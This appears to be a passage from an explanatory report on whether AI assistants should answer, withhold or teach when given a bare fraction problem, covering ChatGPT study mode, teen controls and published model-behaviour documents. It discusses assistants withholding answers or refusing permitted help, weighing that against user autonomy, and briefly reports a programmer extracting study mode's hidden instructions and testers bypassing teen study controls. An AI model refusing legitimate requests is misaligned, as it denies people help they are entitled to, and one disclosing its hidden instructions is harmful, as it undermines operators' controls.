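Nobody has run that trial, but the companies that make assistants have to decide now how an assistant should respond when someone types only (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. A tutor built for a course can assume that its users are taking the course, but a general assistant usually can't tell whether the question comes from a pupil doing homework, a parent checking it, a cook cutting a recipe from six servings to five, or an adult relearning fractions.

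### Three policies

The simplest policy is to answer everyone and offer a separate study mode to people who want teaching. The assistant then doesn't have to guess who wants a lesson, and people who chose to be questioned should mind it less. The weakness is that learners have to see a reason to switch, and someone who has just followed every line of a solution will often think they have already learned it.

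A more protective policy is to ask for an attempt first whenever the person seems to be learning. The best argument for it is that an assistant can still show the solution after an attempt, but a learner who has seen the solution can't try the problem fresh. An attempt also shows what the learner already knows, which largely determines whether a full solution will help. But the assistant has to guess who is learning, often from little evidence. Twelve pasted fraction problems may come from a pupil or from a teacher making an answer key. People can also leave out the word "homework" once they notice that it makes the assistant ask questions.

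The assistant could instead give everyone a full solution written to be studied, then offer a similar problem. For the fractions, that means writing 1/2 = 4/8 next to the subtraction it belongs to, briefly giving the reason, and ending with (5/6 − 1/4) × 3/5, left unsolved. Sweller's experiments on algebra similarly paired examples with problems. The assistant doesn't need to guess why someone is asking, because the cook can read the result and ignore the rest. The policy works badly for an adult who half remembers the method, because reading the steps takes away a chance to recall them. It also relies on the learner to try the second problem, which the assistant will solve too if asked.

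### What the companies offer

Most assistants give ordinary answers and offer an optional mode for learning. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. It replies with guiding questions, hints and short quizzes, and users can switch it on and off during a conversation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025). Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reported at the launch that, in this mode, ChatGPT would tell users who asked outright for the answer that working it out was a better way to learn.

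Study mode began as a set of written instructions to the ordinary model, much like the guarded tutors in the school trials. The programmer Simon Willison tried several ways of getting ChatGPT to reveal them and got the same text each time (Willison, 2025). OpenAI chose instructions over retraining so it could change them quickly in response to students, and accepted that the mode would sometimes behave inconsistently. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

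According to OpenAI's help page *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, the mode may sometimes give a direct answer. In one of the page's sample prompts, a learner stuck on factoring quadratics asks for one worked example and then a similar problem to try. So a person can choose study mode and still ask for a full solution to study.

Other people can turn study mode on for a learner. Universities and schools with certain ChatGPT accounts can require it, and then students don't see the switch. Since August 2026, people under 18 have had their own version, ChatGPT for Teens. ChatGPT moves users into it if they give an age from 13 to 17 or the company's system estimates they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set "Study hours", during which new chats start in study mode.

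These controls are easy to get around. Study hours don't apply to conversations that are already open, and a university's requirement doesn't cover custom chatbots or project folders. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, a unit of Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for children, found that teenagers could press a "Show me the answer" button to skip the tutoring, or leave Study hours by deleting the word "@study" from the message box (*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*). The columnist Brian X. Chen also found that the teen version still does a user's homework (*Why my conversations with 'ChatGPT for Teens' made me very worried*, The Star, 2026).

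The answer button can be justified because it gives a beginner who lacks a step a way forward, as the last hint in the Cognitive Tutor does. It is harder to justify when it appears before the learner has tried anything, at least in a mode that a parent switched on.

Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude in April 2025, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini that August. Both are optional, and learners can return to ordinary chat when they like. Claude's mode, like ChatGPT's, guides students to an answer without doing the work for them, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*.

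OpenAI's help page and launch announcement give no figures on how many people use study mode. The closest evidence comes from tools that schools and universities provided, such as Khanmigo and the Maryland course assistant, which most students used little or not at all. If people use optional study modes as rarely, nearly everyone gets the default, which is to give the answer.

### What the companies want their models to do

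OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave, and these apply outside the study modes too. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the change as a way to help models use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

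An assistant that does all of someone's fractions doesn't strengthen their ability to do fractions, but one that refuses overrides their choice, and agency includes choosing. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post, quotes a passage in which OpenAI discusses this tension. The company doesn't want its models to follow instructions only literally or to aim for immediate approval. It also doesn't want them to decide privately what someone "really" wants, which it describes as "risking paternalism or worse". It wants them to consider how a person might see the request after thinking about it, raise that where appropriate, and leave the decision to the person.

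One of OpenAI's examples is someone who might regret sending an angry email. The company also mentions people who recognise that a choice that seems harder in the moment "better serves their deeper commitments". The passage isn't about studying, but it describes a learner tempted by a ready answer quite well. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Most people would agree about the angry email, but the learner is a difficult case because a single copied answer does little harm and the harm only builds up over weeks.

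*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document that Anthropic uses to train Claude, reaches a similar position by different reasoning. It accepts people's reliance on the assistant if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills. By that test, an adult who has mentioned relearning fractions should get different treatment from one who hasn't, even if both type the same problem.

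Askell and colleagues prefer judgement to fixed rules because they worry that a model trained to follow a narrow rule where it doesn't serve the person could come to care more about covering itself than about meeting people's needs. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses emotions. "Never solve a homework problem" looks like a similar rule, since a model that followed it strictly would refuse a beginner who needed to see one solution.

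These documents describe aims that models don't always meet. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

### The case against withholding

An adult who needs an answer at work, or is in the middle of cooking, loses time whenever the assistant asks a question before answering, and may find the questions insulting. Anthropic wants Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", and an assistant that insists that they try first has decided for them that they should be practising. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives human autonomy as a reason for having models follow instructions instead of acting on their own view of what is good for society.

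Withholding an answer can also fail to make learners work it out themselves. A learner who asks one question and gets three back may paste the problem into a different chatbot. If that chatbot gives only "5/16", the learner gets less help than a worked solution would have given. Most of the physics students in Göttingen did not choose the questioning chatbot for their homework, although they had come to university to learn physics. Someone with no interest in learning would presumably be even less patient.

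How much this objection weighs depends on who is asking and how much the assistant demands. Let p be the chance that the person wants to learn, b the benefit to a learner of being asked to try first, and c the cost to anyone else. Asking for an attempt is worthwhile on average if

p × b > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (b + c).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner gains three times as much as another person loses. Asking is then worthwhile when more than one in four people who send such a message are learners. If the gain and loss are equal, more than half must be learners. A flat refusal makes c large. A single question that people can ignore makes c small, so it is worth asking even when few of the people are learners. Learners who leave in annoyance reduce b. Nobody has published good estimates of p, b or c, so the formula can't settle the argument, but it shows why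 a short invitation to try is easier to justify than withholding the answer.

The assistant's guess about p may also be poor. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute registered accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts never switched to the teen version in many days of testing. A person's purpose may be easier to infer from a message than their age is from an account, but a product that can fail to act on a plain statement of age could also miss a hint that someone is studying.

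### Asking for the answer when tired

The autonomy objection depends on a person's latest request being the best guide to what they want, but people can ask for an answer even when they would generally prefer to work it out themselves. Suppose an adult learning fractions tells the assistant on Monday never to give them a full solution before they have tried. On Thursday, tired, they type "just tell me". Either response would go against one of their wishes, so respecting their choices doesn't settle whether the assistant should answer.

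In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year before the revision, a user's new instruction replaces their earlier one if the two conflict. That makes sense for most things, such as the language of a reply, but less sense for a rule the user set because they expected to be tempted. Holding them to it isn't obviously paternalistic, since the assistant would be applying their own rule and not its idea of what is good for them. OpenAI warns against treating a prediction of what someone might eventually decide as a decision already made, but that warning doesn't apply here, because the user did decide on the rule.

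Still, the assistant can't know why they changed their mind. They may have given up for the night, or need the result for something else. They may also have tried for half an hour and got nowhere, in which case cognitive load theory suggests that seeing the solution would serve Monday's goal better than another hint. The assistant could reasonably remind them of their rule once, ask where they got stuck, and give the full solution if they ask again.

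One reminder may not be enough, because INSEAD Knowledge's account of help on demand suggests that people ask too often even when they know it harms them. A learner who expects this could set a stronger rule in advance, such as having the assistant wait ten minutes before showing a solution. The answer would still be available, but less convenient to get when the learner is tempted. Study hours already work a little like this, although a parent often sets them, and the help page describes them only for teenagers' accounts. None of the trials described so far tested whether learners would set such a rule or keep it.

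### The same fractions from three people

Suppose first that an adult relearning fractions for a course asks how to do (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The assistant could ask them to write 1/2 in eighths, and offer to show the whole solution if they prefer. If they reply "4/8", they can do the step that beginners usually can't, so the assistant can leave them to finish. If they stop at 3/8 × 5/6 = 15/48, the assistant can confirm the method, point out that dividing the top and bottom by 3 gives 5/16, and suggest another problem for a few days later.

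If they reply "1/8", they have changed the bottom of the fraction but not the top. More questions would probably send them searching for a rule they don't know. The assistant should show the full solution and explain that cutting each half into four equal pieces makes eighths, so one half is four eighths. Then it should give them (5/6 − 1/4) × 3/5 to do without help. If they subtract the tops and the bottoms and get 4/2, the assistant can ask whether taking a quarter away from 5/6 could leave 2, then show them the conversion to twelfths.

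The evidence favours asking adults who know the step to try it, and giving those who don't a solution followed by a problem. Both recommendations rest on experiments that compared learners with different levels of knowledge. The trials described so far didn't test an assistant that chose between the two after one question, although Chung's Python course, which adjusted problems to each student, is encouraging. The evidence also doesn't show how many questions adults will tolerate before getting on with the problem.

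Now suppose someone cooking for five asks how much stock to pour. Their recipe serves six and needs 7/8 of a litre of stock, but they are replacing half a litre of that with wine. The assistant should say 5/16 of a litre, or about 310 ml, which is more useful in a kitchen. It should not ask them to try the problem first or offer them another one. Research on learning has little bearing on this case because they don't mind forgetting the method tomorrow. Answering by default is right here because it gives them what they asked for. If they ask a similar question every week, the assistant might offer once to show them how to scale a recipe, though it is unknown whether people welcome that.

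The hardest message to answer is one that contains only the problem. Replying with just "5/16" is enough for a cook but gives a learner nothing to study. Requiring an attempt first helps some learners and obstructs everyone else. The best-supported compromise is to give the result on the first line, then the three steps with a few words on why 1/2 equals 4/8, then a one-line offer of a similar problem. Experiments by Kumar and colleagues and by Pardos and Bhandari support including the explanation, and a cook can stop reading after the first line.

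This reply does have a drawback for a learner who could have solved the problem alone, since they see the result before trying. Putting the steps first would not help much, because the steps give away the method. The assistant could hide the solution behind a button, under the question "Do you want to try it first?" That adds one tap for the cook and gives the learner a moment to decide. But it also adds a decision to every small calculation, and a person who does twenty a day might reasonably turn the feature off.

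Someone who sends a second and third problem of the same kind, or a photo of a worksheet, is more likely to be practising than someone who sends a single problem. This raises p in the formula and makes it easier to justify asking once whether they want to try the next one themselves. They might still be a parent checking homework, but they can say so in a few words.

We also don't know whether people would accept the offer of a similar problem, and Khanmigo's record gives little reason for optimism. A company could quickly test this by making the offer to a random half of the people who send only a fraction problem, then counting how many write an answer to the new one. To find out whether those people learned anything, it would have to ask them to solve another problem a week later without the assistant.
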